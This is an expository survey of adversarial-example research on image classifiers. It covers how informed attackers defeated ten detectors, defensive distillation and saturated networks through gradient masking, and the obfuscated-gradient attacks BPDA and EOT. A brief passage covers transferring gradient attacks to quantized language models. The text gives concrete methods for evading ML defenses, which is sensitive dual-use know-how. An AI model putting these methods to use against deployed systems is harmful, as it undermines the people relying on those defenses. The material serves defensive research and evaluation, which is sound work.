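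The perfect-knowledge attack on F_secured succeeded every time. Its target was always one of the ten digits, so any image that reached its target was both misclassified and undetected. The mean distortion rose only from 2.05 to 2.26. F_secured could recognize adversarial examples for F_base, but it had adversarial examples of its own that were almost as close to the original images.

The limited-knowledge attacker trained a substitute network with the same defense on half the training data, and the owner trained the real network on the other half. Carlini and Wagner made adversarial examples for the substitute and tried them on the real network. The examples succeeded 98% of the time, with a mean distortion of 5.3, compared with 2.05 for the undefended network. Most of the increase arose because examples need more distortion to transfer to another network. When Carlini and Wagner repeated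 the experiment with two undefended networks, the success rate was again 98% and the distortion was 5.1, so the defense itself added only about 4%.

Zhitao Gong and colleagues had a similar idea but kept the classifier as it was and trained a separate network to tell adversarial images from natural ones. An attacker now has two networks to fool. Carlini and Wagner combined them into a single function G that behaves like an eleven-class classifier:

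G(x)ᵢ = Z_F(x)ᵢ for the ten digits

G(x)₁₁ = (Z_D(x) + 1) · maxⱼ Z_F(x)ⱼ

Z_F gives the classifier's logits, and Z_D is the detector's score, which is positive when the detector classifies an image as adversarial. Suppose the highest digit logit is 12. If the detector's score is 0.5, the eleventh class gets 1.5 × 12 = 18, so G chooses that class. If the score is −0.5, the eleventh class gets 0.5 × 12 = 6, so G chooses the digit. An image that G assigns to the wrong digit has therefore fooled the classifier and passed the detector.

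Carlini and Wagner chose this form because G is mostly linear in the two networks' scores, which keeps the loss on a scale that the attack can handle. They could then run the ordinary attack on G, and it succeeded every time with a mean distortion of 2.31, although the detector had caught 98% of the oblivious attacks. In the slides of a talk on the study, they give the general rule of minimizing over the full defense and computing gradients through all of it.

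### Weak and strong oblivious attacks

Oblivious tests can also mislead because their results depend heavily on the strength of the attack. The detector of Metzen and colleagues is a small network that reads the output of one of the classifier's inner layers. On CIFAR-10, Carlini and Wagner's version caught 99% of adversarial images from FGSM and JSMA. Against their own attack, it caught 81% and also rejected 28% of natural images. None of these attacks was designed to evade the detector. With perfect knowledge, they defeated it completely by attacking G. This increased the mean distortion by 34%, from 0.169 to 0.227, but the altered images still looked the same as the originals.

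Metzen and colleagues had already found that the detector could fail against an informed attacker. Their dynamic adversary takes small steps that combine two gradients:

xₙ₊₁ = Clip( xₙ + α · [ (1 − σ) · sign(∇ₓJ_cls) + σ · sign(∇ₓJ_det) ] )

J_cls is the classifier's loss on the correct label, and J_det is the detector's loss on the label "adversarial". Increasing J_cls pushes the image toward a wrong label, and increasing J_det makes the detector more likely to classify it as natural. The constant σ sets the balance between the two losses, and Clip keeps each pixel within the budget, which here is one brightness step out of 255. At σ = 0.3 and σ = 0.4, the classifier's accuracy fell below 30%, while the detector did little better than chance at distinguishing successful adversarial images from natural ones.

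They then trained a new detector against this adversary, generating fresh examples with random values of σ throughout training. It was right more than 70% of the time for every σ, on a task where guessing gives 50%. This is an improvement, although the test used the same kind of attack as the training. Carlini and Wagner attacked a detector trained on a fixed set of adversarial examples, so their result does not directly measure the new detector's robustness. Metzen and colleagues also noted that access to the detector is a stronger assumption than access to the classifier. A system often has to show users the classifier's answers, but it can hide the detector's output.

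Two other detectors failed against a stronger oblivious attack by Carlini and Wagner. Xin Li and Fuxin Li had built a chain of simple classifiers that examine successive layers of the network and reject an image if any of them flags it. Against an early attack by Szegedy and colleagues, the first classifier in the chain had caught 80% of adversarial images with no false alarms. Against Carlini and Wagner's attack on MNIST, it caught 62% and rejected 37% of natural images, and the full chain rejected 92% of natural images. Grosse and colleagues' other proposal is a statistical test of whether two sets of images come from the same distribution. According to the first version of the study, the test could detect FGSM or JSMA with 50 images, but it missed Carlini and Wagner's attack on CIFAR-10 even with 10,000.

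The dataset matters as well. Reuben Feinman and colleagues proposed a detector that checks whether an image resembles training images with the same label. If the network labels x as class t, the detector computes

KDE(x) = (1/|Xₜ|) · Σ exp( −‖h(x) − h(s)‖² / σ² ), summed over all s in Xₜ

Here Xₜ is the set of training images of class t, h(x) is the output of the network's last hidden layer, and σ controls how quickly a training image's influence falls off with distance. The sum is a kernel density estimate, which is large when many training images of class t produce outputs close to h(x). The detector rejects an image when the estimate is too low.

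This method detected Carlini and Wagner's oblivious attack on MNIST, but it could not work on CIFAR-10 because 80% of the adversarial images had a higher density than the originals. The attack had made these images look more typical of the wrong class than the originals were of the right one, although it was not designed to do so.

To defeat the detector on MNIST, they added a term to the loss that penalizes any image with a density below the median for training images. They first found an ordinary adversarial example and then modified it until the detector accepted it. This raised the mean distortion from 2.05 to 3.81, at which point people begin to notice the changes. An attacker who had only 5% of the training data, none of which the owner had used, succeeded with the same distortion, so secrecy gave no further protection.

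### An informed attack that failed

Feinman and colleagues' other detector uses dropout, which switches off a random selection of a network's neurons. Designers normally use it only in training, but here it stays on when the network classifies an image. The detector runs the network L times, with different neurons switched off each time, and measures how much the output probabilities Fᵣ(x) vary:

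U(x) = (1/L) · Σᵣ ‖Fᵣ(x)‖² − ‖ (1/L) · Σᵣ Fᵣ(x) ‖²

For example, suppose there are two classes and two runs. If both runs give the probabilities (1, 0), then U = 1 − 1 = 0. If one gives (1, 0) and the other (0, 1), the average is (0.5, 0.5), whose squared length is 0.5, so U = 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. The detector rejects an image when U exceeds a threshold τ, which was 0.02 in the MNIST test. The detector assumes that a natural image keeps its label whichever neurons are off, while an adversarial one often does not. Against Carlini and Wagner's oblivious attack, it caught 75% of the adversarial images on MNIST and 95% on CIFAR-10.

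They first tried the method that had defeated Gong's detector. They built an eleven-class function in which the extra class scores (1 + U(x) − τ) times the highest logit, so it has the highest score exactly when U(x) exceeds τ. The function is logically correct because any image it assigns to a wrong class has also passed the detector. Yet the attack mostly failed, and the detector caught 60% of the adversarial images.

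The scale of the loss caused this. U depends on probabilities rather than logits, so no single value of the constant c worked for the whole search. The same problem had weakened attacks on undefended networks.

Carlini and Wagner therefore stopped trying to lower U directly. They fixed K random selections of neurons, which gives K ordinary networks with logits Z₁ to Z_K, and minimized the sum of the usual losses over all of them:

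ℓ′(x′) = Σⱼ ℓ_Zⱼ(x′)

If all K networks assign the image to the target class, a new random selection will very probably do so too, and U will be small. Lowering the new loss therefore defeats the detector, even though the loss contains no term for it. The loss consists only of logit losses, so it stays on a workable scale. With this loss, the attack succeeded 98% of the time.

The attacker had the same knowledge in both attempts. Someone who stopped after the first would have concluded that the detector kept much of its strength against a fully informed attacker.

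This detector was nonetheless the most successful of the ten. The informed attack needed a mean distortion of 3.68 on MNIST and 1.1 on CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 figure is about five times the usual amount, but the changes to the pictures were still invisible. Carlini and Wagner call this detector the only one they did not completely break. The attacker has to find an image that fools many versions of the network, which is nearly as hard as making an example that transfers to an unknown network, so secrecy adds little protection. The MNIST examples fooled a separately trained network 90% of the time, and increasing the distortion by 15% raised this to 98%.

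### Border pixels

Dan Hendrycks and Kevin Gimpel based a detector on principal component analysis (PCA), which describes each image as a weighted sum of fixed patterns, called components. The components are ordered by how much the training images vary along them, so the first few account for most of the differences between images and the last ones for almost none. They observed that adversarial images have unusually large weights on the last components. Carlini and Wagner reproduced this on MNIST and found a very large difference between adversarial and normal images.

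They then traced the cause to the border pixels. MNIST digits are centered on a black background, so pixels near the edge are almost always exactly zero. In the first version of the paper, they report that the top two rows are entirely black in 99.9% of the images. The last principal components consist mostly of these border pixels, and the last 74 of the 784 together account for less than 10⁻³⁰ of the variance. An attack not designed to avoid the border changes some of these pixels slightly, which clearly alters components that are otherwise close to zero.

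The detector was therefore recognizing images whose border was not quite black. This works only on datasets like MNIST, and only against attacks that don't try to keep the border black. On CIFAR-10, Carlini and Wagner found no detectable difference between natural and adversarial images. Even on MNIST, an attacker who knows about the detector can change only the earlier components. Carlini and Wagner found that such adversarial examples exist and that the detector misses them.

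Arjun Bhagoji and colleagues had used the same observation to build a classifier that uses only the first K components, so that an attacker cannot exploit the others. Fooling a simple fully connected network took almost three times as much distortion with K = 25 as with all 784 components. But fooling an undefended convolutional network, the usual type for images, took even more. When Carlini and Wagner put the PCA step in front of a convolutional network, its robustness did not change. The improvement had come from comparing the defense with an unusually weak network.

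### The overall result

The last of the ten detectors, also by Li and Li, blurs each image by averaging every 3 × 3 block of pixels before classifying it. The blur restored the correct label for 80% of adversarial images when the attacker didn't know about it. But averaging is a convolution with fixed weights, so an informed attacker can treat the blur as another layer of the network. Attacks that did this needed no more distortion than attacks on the network without the blur.

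| Detector | Against an oblivious attacker | Extra distortion for an informed attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Extra class (Grosse) | Caught 98.5% on MNIST | 10% on MNIST |
| Separate network (Gong) | Caught 98% on MNIST | 13% on MNIST |
| Network on an inner layer (Metzen and colleagues) | Caught 81% on CIFAR-10, with 28% false alarms | 34% on CIFAR-10 |
| PCA of pixels (Hendrycks and Gimpel) | Worked on MNIST only | None |
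| First K components only (Bhagoji) | Not tested | None compared with an ordinary convolutional network |
| PCA of inner layers (Li and Li) | Mostly false alarms | None |
| Test on sets of images (Grosse) | Failed | None |
| Kernel density (Feinman) | Worked on MNIST only | 86% on MNIST, none on CIFAR-10 |
| Dropout (Feinman) | Caught 75% on MNIST, 95% on CIFAR-10 | 80% on MNIST, about fivefold on CIFAR-10 |
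| Blur (Li and Li) | Corrected 80% | None |

Carlini and Wagner count six of the ten detectors as significantly less effective than their designers believed, even against an oblivious attacker. Informed attacks defeated all ten. Five did not increase the distortion at all, and three increased it slightly. Carlini and Wagner describe the remaining two, kernel density and dropout, as effective only on simple datasets. This fits kernel density but not dropout, which by their own figures raised the distortion more on CIFAR-10 than on MNIST.

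They concluded that no known property separates adversarial examples from natural images. The study supports the slightly narrower claim that none of the properties used by these ten detectors can separate them. Among other things, they recommended that designers test with strong iterative attacks, show that an attacker who knows the detector cannot evade it, and report how many adversarial images it catches at a false-alarm rate of 1%. They thought much of this might seem obvious, but most of the papers they examined had followed none of their recommendations.

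### Combining weak detectors

Several detectors might work together even if each fails alone, because an attacker would have to fool them all with the same image. Warren He and colleagues, including Carlini, tested this with adaptive attacks on three combined defenses, using 100 randomly chosen images from each dataset and excluding those the network misclassified.

One of the three was feature squeezing, which simplifies an image in two ways. It reduces the number of brightness levels, which should remove small changes to many pixels, and replaces each pixel with the median of its neighborhood, which should remove large changes to a few. The detector rejects the image if the network's output probabilities differ too much between the versions. Its reported accuracy was 99.74% on a mixture of natural images and adversarial images from static FGSM and JSMA attacks. The adaptive attack succeeded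 on every image. On MNIST it needed a mean distortion of 4.76, compared with 3.86 to defeat the reduction in brightness levels alone and 1.38 for the undefended network.

On CIFAR-10 the combination appeared weaker than one of its parts, with a distortion of 0.60 against 0.95 for the reduced brightness levels alone. The whole detector should hardly be easier to defeat than one component, so the search against that component probably missed much closer adversarial examples. Measured distortion can therefore overstate a defense's strength, as robust accuracy can.

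Another of the three defenses combines a general classifier with specialists that each distinguish only some of the classes, and rejects images on which their joint confidence is low. He et al. made all the relevant classifiers agree on the wrong digit with high confidence. This took a mean distortion of 3.87, only 6% more than fooling a single classifier at a comparable confidence.

For the last test, He and colleagues combined three detectors that were not designed to work together: Gong's separate network, the inner-layer network of Metzen and colleagues, and kernel density. The system rejected an image if any one of them did. They took the highest of the three scores as Z_D and attacked the same function G as before. The distortion on CIFAR-10 rose by about 60%, from 0.11 to 0.18, but the changes were still imperceptible. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) later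 cited the work for the observation that a combination is usually not much stronger than its strongest part.

He and colleagues suspected that transferability was part of the reason, so they made adversarial examples to evade each detector alone and tested them on the other two. Examples aimed at Gong's detector evaded Metzen's 43% of the time, and those aimed at Metzen's evaded Gong's 51%. Both kinds evaded kernel density more than 90% of the time, though this means little because kernel density hardly works on CIFAR-10. Examples aimed at kernel density evaded the other two only about 20% of the time.

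*Adversarial Learning in Statistical Classification* (2019) objects to assuming an informed attacker. It considers it realistic that an attacker knows the classifier fully but knows nothing about the detector, because there are many possible detectors and no standard one, so the attacker could not easily guess which is in use. It adds that nobody had shown that attacks on a stand-in detector transfer well to the real one. But Carlini and Wagner had shown this in 2017 for an attacker who knows the kind of detector. Examples they made for one copy of the detector of Metzen and colleagues evaded another copy, trained on different data, 84% of the time, and 98% with somewhat more distortion. The objection is stronger for an attacker who has to guess the kind, but an attacker who guessed wrong between the two neural-network detectors still succeeded about half the time.

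## How gradient masking works and how it was named

An attacker who knows a defense completely can still fail if the attack relies on gradients that the defended model does not provide. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016) named this problem *gradient masking* in the paper that introduced the substitute-model attack, and applied the term to defenses that build a model without useful gradients. Such a model still misclassifies some slightly altered inputs, but an attacker can't find them by following its gradient.

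Their example is a nearest-neighbor classifier, which gives each input the label of the most similar training example. A tiny change to the input almost never changes which training example is most similar, so the output stays constant and its gradient is zero. A somewhat larger change can bring the input closer to an example from another class, making the label wrong. Earlier work had fooled such classifiers by attacking a smoothed version, whose output varies gradually, and then using the resulting adversarial examples against the original.

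The first version of the paper, released in February 2016 as *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Deep Learning Systems using Adversarial Examples*, has no section on defenses. Papernot and colleagues introduced the term "gradient masking" in a later version, where they tested the two defenses they considered most successful at the time, defensive distillation and adversarial training. Gradient masking can also arise unintentionally, as it did in the neural networks of the 2013 PDF test.

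### Defensive distillation

Distillation originally meant training a small network to imitate a large one. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, turned it into a defense by using two networks of the same size. Their method depends on a constant T in the softmax, called the temperature:

Fᵢ(x) = exp(Zᵢ(x)/T) / Σⱼ exp(Zⱼ(x)/T)

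An ordinary softmax has T = 1. A higher temperature makes the probabilities more equal. The procedure has four steps:

1. Train a first network at a high temperature, such as T = 100.
2. Run this network on every training image and record its probabilities at the same temperature. A label such as "80% a 7, 20% a 1" then replaces the original label "7".
3. Train a second network of the same design on the new labels, again at T = 100.
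4. Set the temperature to 1 and use the second network to classify images.

Papernot and colleagues reasoned that large gradients help an attacker because a small change to the input then has a large effect on the output. They expected the new labels to produce a smoother network with smaller gradients. In their tests, distillation reduced the success rate of JSMA, an attack that changes a few pixels by a large amount, from 95.89% to 0.45% on MNIST and from 87.89% to 5.11% on CIFAR-10. It also shrank the gradients by a factor of up to 10³⁰, which they presented as the explanation for the improvement. A follow-up paper, *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* (Papernot and McDaniel, 2016), reported a similar result for FGSM on MNIST. With ε = 0.3, the attack's success rate fell from 88.03% to less than 1.5% at T = 100.

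The attacker in these tests had the network's parameters but ran standard attacks without adjusting for the change of temperature. To see why that matters, suppose there are two classes, A and B, and the second network has learned to give A a probability of 75% at T = 100. The softmax divides the logits by 100, and A's logit must exceed B's by about 1.1 after the division, since that gives B a probability of 1/(1 + e^1.1), or about 0.25. The gap before the division must therefore be about 110.

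In step 4, the temperature drops to 1 but the logits stay the same. B's probability is now 1/(1 + e^110), or about 1.7 × 10⁻⁴⁸. The smallest positive number that the usual 32-bit format can store is about 1.4 × 10⁻⁴⁵, so the computer rounds B's probability to zero. If A is the correct class, the input gradient of the cross-entropy loss is

∇ₓL = P(B) · ∇ₓ(Z_B − Z_A)

The attacker needs the second factor, which is the direction that moves the image toward B fastest, but the computer multiplies it by zero. FGSM then takes the sign of zero, which is zero, and returns the original image.

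Carlini and Wagner found that real distilled networks behave this way. A network trained at temperature T has to make its logits about T times larger to reach the same probabilities. The absolute values of the logits added up to an average of 5.8 on their undefended network and 482 on one distilled at T = 100. On the distilled network, the probabilities of the wrong classes and the gradient both rounded to zero for most images.

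### Breaking distillation

The simplest fix is to undo step 4 while computing the gradient. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, divided the logits by T before the softmax. In the example, this brings the gap back to 1.1 and B's probability back to 0.25, so the gradient is no longer zero. The classifier's answers don't change, because dividing all the logits by the same positive number preserves their order.

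They made this change to JSMA, and two smaller changes to how it selects pixels. The modified attack produced the chosen wrong label for 96.4% of MNIST images, changing 36 pixels on average. On an undefended network, it succeeded 86% of the time and changed 45 pixels. They acknowledged that the comparison is not entirely fair, because they had modified the attack to work on distilled networks. Still, the results give no sign that distillation made the network harder to fool.

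Their stronger attacks use a loss on the logits and never compute the softmax, so the temperature cannot affect them in this way. These attacks succeeded on every image, whether they measured distance by L2, by L∞ or by the number of changed pixels. The L∞ attack needed about as much distortion as on undefended networks, and the other two needed slightly more. Carlini and Wagner also trained networks at temperatures from 1 to 100. As in the original tests, JSMA's success rate fell quickly as the temperature rose, but the mean L2 distance to the nearest adversarial example they could find hardly changed (its correlation with temperature was −0.05).

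Some attacks fail on distilled networks even when the gradient doesn't round to zero. One is a version of JSMA that uses logits. It gives equal weight to a change in any logit, even that of a class too far behind to affect the result, and distillation magnifies these irrelevant changes. FGSM also remained ineffective after Carlini and Wagner divided the logits by T, and they could not explain why.

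An attacker can also avoid using the distilled network's gradient. Papernot and colleagues distilled networks at temperatures of 5, 10 and 100 and trained an ordinary substitute on each one's labels. Adversarial examples made on the substitute evaded the defense at all three temperatures. Carlini and Wagner made adversarial examples on an undefended network and transferred them to a distilled one without querying it. The examples needed a confidence setting of κ = 40 to transfer every time, compared with κ = 20 between two undefended networks, so distillation made transfer harder but did not prevent it.

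Papernot and McDaniel, two of distillation's designers, accepted these results. In *Extending Defensive Distillation* (2017), they wrote that the defense destroys the gradients that attacks rely on "instead of reducing the model's error". They proposed a variant that keeps the temperature at 1 throughout and adds a class for images the first network is uncertain about. White-box attacks and transferred examples fooled it at similar rates, which they took as a sign that it was less prone to masking. They tested it only on MNIST, called the evaluation preliminary, and found that one attack could still evade it at some settings.

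### Masking that training produces unasked

Papernot and colleagues also tested adversarial training on MNIST, using FGSM to make the training examples. They then compared two FGSM attacks, one run on the defended network itself and one run on a substitute, with the resulting examples transferred to the defended network.

| Training ε | Attack ε | Success of examples made on the defended network | Success of examples made on the substitute |
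|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.3 | 10.12% | 38.54% |
| 0.15 | 0.4 | 43.29% | 71.25% |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.91% | 1.31% |
| 0.3 | 0.4 | 29.56% | 10.30% |

In the first two rows, the attack budget is larger than the training budget, so some attacks should succeed. The difference between the attacks is the evidence of masking. The attacker who could read the network's parameters had more information than the one who could not, but succeeded much less often. The defended network's gradient must have led FGSM away from adversarial examples that were within the budget. Papernot and colleagues concluded that training on small perturbations masks gradients. Because the transfer attack mostly failed when they trained with ε = 0.3, they considered training on larger perturbations more promising.

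Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, found masking at ε = 0.3 as well. They used a different network, so the figures are not directly comparable, but they also tried a stronger attack. It takes a small random step before it computes the gradient:

x′ = x + α · sign(random noise)

x_adv = x′ + (ε − α) · sign(∇L(x′, y))

The two steps together stay within the budget ε. On MNIST, ε was 0.3 and α was 0.05. On ImageNet, ε was 16/256 and α was 8/256, and the attack targeted the class to which the network assigned the lowest probability. The table gives the share of images misclassified.

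| Network | FGSM on the network itself | FGSM examples from another, undefended network | Random step, then FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, undefended | 71.4% | 62.4% | 75.3% |
| MNIST, adversarially trained | 3.6% | 18.2% | 34.1% |
| ImageNet, undefended | 69.7% | 43.8% | 80.1% |
| ImageNet, adversarially trained | 26.8% | 36.5% | 64.3% |

Transferred examples do worse than a direct attack on the undefended networks, as expected, but better on the adversarially trained ones. The random step helps a little on undefended networks and greatly on adversarially trained ones. A larger gradient step does not explain this improvement, since the gradient step is only ε − α, and plain FGSM with that budget was weaker than FGSM with the full ε on every network.

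The random step helps because it changes where the attacker computes the gradient. Tramèr and colleagues plotted the adversarially trained network's loss around an MNIST image. The loss rose sharply very close to the image in the direction of the network's own gradient, but changed very little farther along. It kept rising in the direction of another network's gradient until the predicted label was wrong.

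In a simplified example with one pixel, brightening the pixel lowers the loss at first, but the loss starts to climb after a change of 0.02, and the label flips at 0.2. FGSM measures the slope at the original image, so it darkens the pixel, which is the wrong direction. If a random step has already brightened the pixel by 0.05, the slope there points the right way, and a further step of 0.25 flips the label.

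FGSM training can encourage such a bend because it makes each training example from the network's current gradient. The network can lower its loss on these examples either by classifying all nearby images correctly, which is difficult, or by changing its gradient so that FGSM produces weak examples. The measurements of Tramèr and colleagues suggest that the gradient did change in this way to some extent. The undefended MNIST network misclassified only 24.7% of the examples made on the adversarially trained network, against 62.4% of those made on another undefended network. In many cases the perturbation traced the digit. When they replaced the image with the signs of its gradient, the adversarially trained network still gave the right answer 43% of the time.

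To fix this, they generated some of the training examples on other, fixed networks, so that the network being trained could not affect the strength of those examples. This greatly improved resistance to transferred examples but slightly reduced accuracy on ordinary images and under white-box attack. They had also tried training on MNIST with the random-step attack, but this did not make the network more robust.

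### Catastrophic overfitting

Training with FGSM takes much less computation than training with PGD, but it can fail abruptly. Within a few epochs (passes through the training data), the network's accuracy under PGD drops to almost zero while its accuracy under FGSM rises sharply. Researchers call this catastrophic overfitting. In ordinary overfitting during adversarial training, robust accuracy declines gradually.

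Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, tracked such a collapse in ResNet18, a common image classifier, trained with FGSM on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255. Accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 45% to 0.5% in a single epoch. Pan then repeated the training and saved the weights every 100 batches. Between two consecutive saves, accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 44% to 11%, while accuracy on unaltered images rose from 73% to 80%.

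Over the same 100 batches, the cosine between the FGSM direction and the PGD direction fell from 0.82 to 0.00. A cosine of 1 means two directions coincide, and 0 means they are perpendicular. The FGSM direction therefore no longer pointed toward adversarial examples. From then on the network was in effect training on clean images, which fits the rise in ordinary accuracy.

Pan describes the final state as gradient masking. The network's robust accuracy rose to 86% against PGD with three steps, but ten steps were enough to defeat it. Pan's explanation resembles the one for distillation. If the last layer increases the gap between the highest logit and the others, no label changes, but the gradient of the cross-entropy shrinks exponentially with the gap. An attack with few steps gets stuck on the resulting flat surface.

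To find out why training doesn't correct the problem, Pan compared the collapsed weights w with w̄, a running average of the weights during training. The average stayed robust throughout the collapse, with 44% to 46% accuracy under PGD. Pan then moved in a straight line from one to the other:

w(a) = w̄ + a · (w − w̄), with a going from 0 to 1

After the collapse, the network lost 69% to 77% of its robustness along this line, but the training loss stayed within 7.5% of its usual level. Training adjusts the weights only to lower that loss, so it has almost no tendency to move them back. This helps explain why a collapse persists, but it is a weaker explanation of why the weights start to drift in that direction.

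Two other studies describe what the network learns or loses. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) compares the collapse to a backdoor attack, in which someone manipulates the training data so that a network reacts to a hidden pattern, called the trigger. It argues that the network overfits to the perturbation used in training, which then acts as a trigger. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) found that a collapsed network has almost completely forgotten the features that several classes share. Both accounts are compatible with Pan's, because they concern the network's features while Pan's concerns its weights. But the loss of shared features was found in a network that had already collapsed, so it could be either a cause or a result of the collapse.

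*SORA* (2026) groups most of the many proposed fixes into those that add random noise, those that add a penalty to the loss, and those that adjust the attack's step size. In 2020, Eric Wong and colleagues showed that starting FGSM from a random point can prevent the collapse, although training with a random step had not helped Tramèr and colleagues on MNIST. Pan observes that the problem has reappeared in a new form after each fix.

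To counter the collapse, Pan measures accuracy under PGD on separate images after every epoch and, if it has dropped too far, replaces the weights with their running average. Pan combined this with a training method that penalizes differences between a network's logits for clean and altered images. On CIFAR-10, half of the runs collapsed without the resets and none did with them. The resulting networks had 50.45% accuracy under AutoAttack there and 27.15% on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with a hundred classes. The CIFAR-100 result was slightly better than that of a network trained with a multi-step attack, which took about twice as much computation. AutoAttack includes an attack that uses no gradient, so masking probably does not explain these results. However, the resets do not prevent the collapse Pan measured in plain FGSM training, because the running average eventually drifts in that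 case as well.

### Saturated and quantized networks

Some networks lose their gradients inside the hidden layers rather than at the softmax. Nayebi and Ganguli (2017), in *Biologically inspired protection of deep networks from adversarial attacks*, took their idea from nerve cells, whose branches often behave like switches that are either fully on or fully off. A switch ignores small changes in its input, so they expected a network of switches to resist small perturbations. They added a penalty to the training loss that pushes every neuron toward the flat part of its response curve, where it is saturated. For a neuron with a sigmoid response σ(h), which runs from 0 to 1, the penalty is proportional to

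σ(h) · (1 − σ(h))

This is the slope of the sigmoid, the same factor that made the gradients so small in the 2013 PDF test.

On MNIST, FGSM with ε = 0.25 reduced an ordinary sigmoid network to 0% accuracy but left the saturated one at 94.43%. A saturated convolutional network kept 98.45% accuracy, compared with 83.83% for one trained on FGSM examples. Nayebi and Ganguli also reported resistance to iterative attacks. They found that an image's pixels could change a lot with little effect on the output probabilities, and thought this flatness contributed to the robustness.

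Brendel and Bethge (2017) replied within weeks in *Comment on "Biologically inspired protection of deep networks from adversarial attacks"*. They trained their own saturated networks and examined the gradients. In the sigmoid network, more than 98% of the gradient's entries were exactly zero, and the others were sixteen orders of magnitude smaller than in an ordinary network. For 97.9% of the images, every entry was zero, so FGSM changed nothing. On the remaining images, FGSM succeeded 62% of the time.

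Brendel and Bethge fixed the gradients by multiplying the input of each sigmoid by a factor below 1 while computing them. Suppose a neuron's input is 50. Its output is so close to 1 that 32-bit arithmetic rounds it to exactly 1, and the computed slope is zero. With a factor of 0.1, the input becomes 5. The output is still close to 1, at 0.993, but the slope is about 0.007, which 32-bit arithmetic can represent. Brendel and Bethge computed FGSM perturbations on this softened network and applied them to the unmodified network. Its accuracy was 1.7%, compared with 96.6% under plain FGSM. For a network with another type of neuron, they scaled down the last layer instead, and accuracy fell from 98.0% to 8.4%. They did not have the original code, so they could not be certain that the same attack would work on Nayebi and Ganguli's networks. They argued that Nayebi and Ganguli had yet to rule out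 numerical error as the source of the robustness.

Quantization, which stores a network's numbers at low precision to save memory and computing time, has a similar effect. With a spacing of 0.1, for example, a quantized network rounds both 0.52 and 0.53 to 0.5, and the result jumps to 0.6 only when the value passes 0.55. The slope of this function is zero everywhere except at the jumps, where it doesn't exist. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) warn in *Securing LLMs in the Wild*, a survey of language models that run on local devices, that this can make a quantized model look resistant to gradient attacks. An attacker can compute the perturbation on the full-precision version and apply it to the quantized one, because the two have similar gradients overall. According to the survey, these transferred attacks are often more successful against quantized models than against full-precision ones,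 since a small change can move a value past a rounding threshold.

### Why the errors remain

An altered input within the budget counts as an adversarial example based only on which logit is highest. Multiplying every logit by 100 therefore leaves the set of adversarial examples unchanged, even though it can reduce a useful gradient to zero. Distillation and saturation also retrain the network, so they move the boundaries between classes somewhat, but Tramèr and colleagues describe masking defenses in general as leaving those boundaries "mostly untouched".

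Masking also does little against the attackers a system is likely to face. Black-box attackers never had the gradient, so they don't lose anything when it is masked. They can use a substitute model, or a search that needs only the model's outputs. White-box attackers do lose the gradient at first, but they have everything they need to repair it, and rescaling the logits takes almost no effort. Masking reliably stops only an attacker who can read the parameters but runs a standard gradient attack without asking why it failed. Designers do the same when they test their own defense with an unmodified attack.

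A defense can mask gradients and also provide some real robustness. With the random step, Tramèr and colleagues fooled their adversarially trained MNIST network on 34.1% of images, almost ten times the rate for plain FGSM, but the same attack fooled the undefended network on 75.3%. Part of the original improvement therefore remained under a better attack. This test doesn't show how much of the improvement was genuine, because the attack still computed only one gradient per image, and an attack with more steps might have found more errors.

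## Obfuscated gradients: nine defenses from one 2018 conference

Researchers had exposed gradient masking in distilled and saturated networks one defense at a time. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, released in February 2018, Anish Athalye, Carlini and Wagner looked for it in nine defenses accepted for the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine-learning conference. Seven relied on some form of masking, and the new attacks defeated six of these completely and one partly.

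### Masking that follows from the design

Gradient masking sometimes arises during training, as when training on FGSM examples left a network with a gradient that pointed in the wrong direction. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner used the term *obfuscated gradients* for masking that a defense necessarily causes by design. For example, rounding every pixel value before classification makes the gradient zero, whatever the network learns.

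Some designers deliberately used steps that have no gradient, while others used only differentiable operations and broke gradient descent by accident. Masking can also be partly built in and partly learned. In defensive distillation, the gradient rounds to zero because training produces large logits and the designer then lowers the temperature.

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* defines obfuscated gradients as a special case of gradient masking. In the slides for the talk, the short answer to whether they are "just gradient masking" is no, because otherwise seven of the nine defenses would not have relied on them. Given the paper's definition, that is a better argument for a separate name than for a difference in kind. Researchers had known since 2016 that masking is an incomplete defense, but many evidently did not recognize it in these forms.

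### Shattered, stochastic, and vanishing or exploding gradients

*Shattered gradients* are missing or incorrect. The usual cause is a step that isn't differentiable, but numerical instability can also cause them, as can a differentiable step whose gradient doesn't lead toward higher loss. One of the defenses reduces each color value to 3 bits, or eight levels. A slight change to a pixel usually doesn't change its level, so the gradient is zero. An attacker can get around shattered gradients with Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA), which runs the real defense forward but replaces the step that causes the problem with a smooth approximation when computing gradients.

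*Stochastic gradients* come from defenses that make random choices each time they classify an image, such as how to alter the image or which neurons to switch off. A gradient computed for one set of choices can be a poor guide to the next, so the attacker averages gradients over many random draws. This method is called Expectation over Transformation (EOT), and Athalye and other colleagues introduced it in 2017.

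*Vanishing or exploding gradients* arise when a defense runs a network many times, feeding each output back in as the next input. To differentiate through this loop, the attacker has to treat it as one very deep network, so the gradient becomes a product of many factors. If each of 50 steps multiplies the gradient by 0.5, it shrinks to about 10⁻¹⁵ of its original size, and if each multiplies it by 1.5, it grows by a factor of more than 600 million. The proposed solution is reparameterization, in which the attacker searches only among inputs that the loop would leave unchanged and so never has to differentiate through it.

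The three attacks do not match the three types exactly. Two of the nine defenses had vanishing or exploding gradients, but the attacks that reduced their accuracy used BPDA. Reparameterization worked only against an idealized version of one of these two defenses.

### Choosing and attacking the nine

To qualify, a defense had to claim robustness against white-box attackers without a mathematical proof. This excluded two certified defenses, which come with proofs, and the ensemble adversarial training of Tramèr and colleagues, which claimed security only against black-box attackers. These three and the nine make 12 papers, but the slides give the number of defense papers at the conference as 13. An early version of the abstract gave the count as seven of eight defenses rather than seven of nine.

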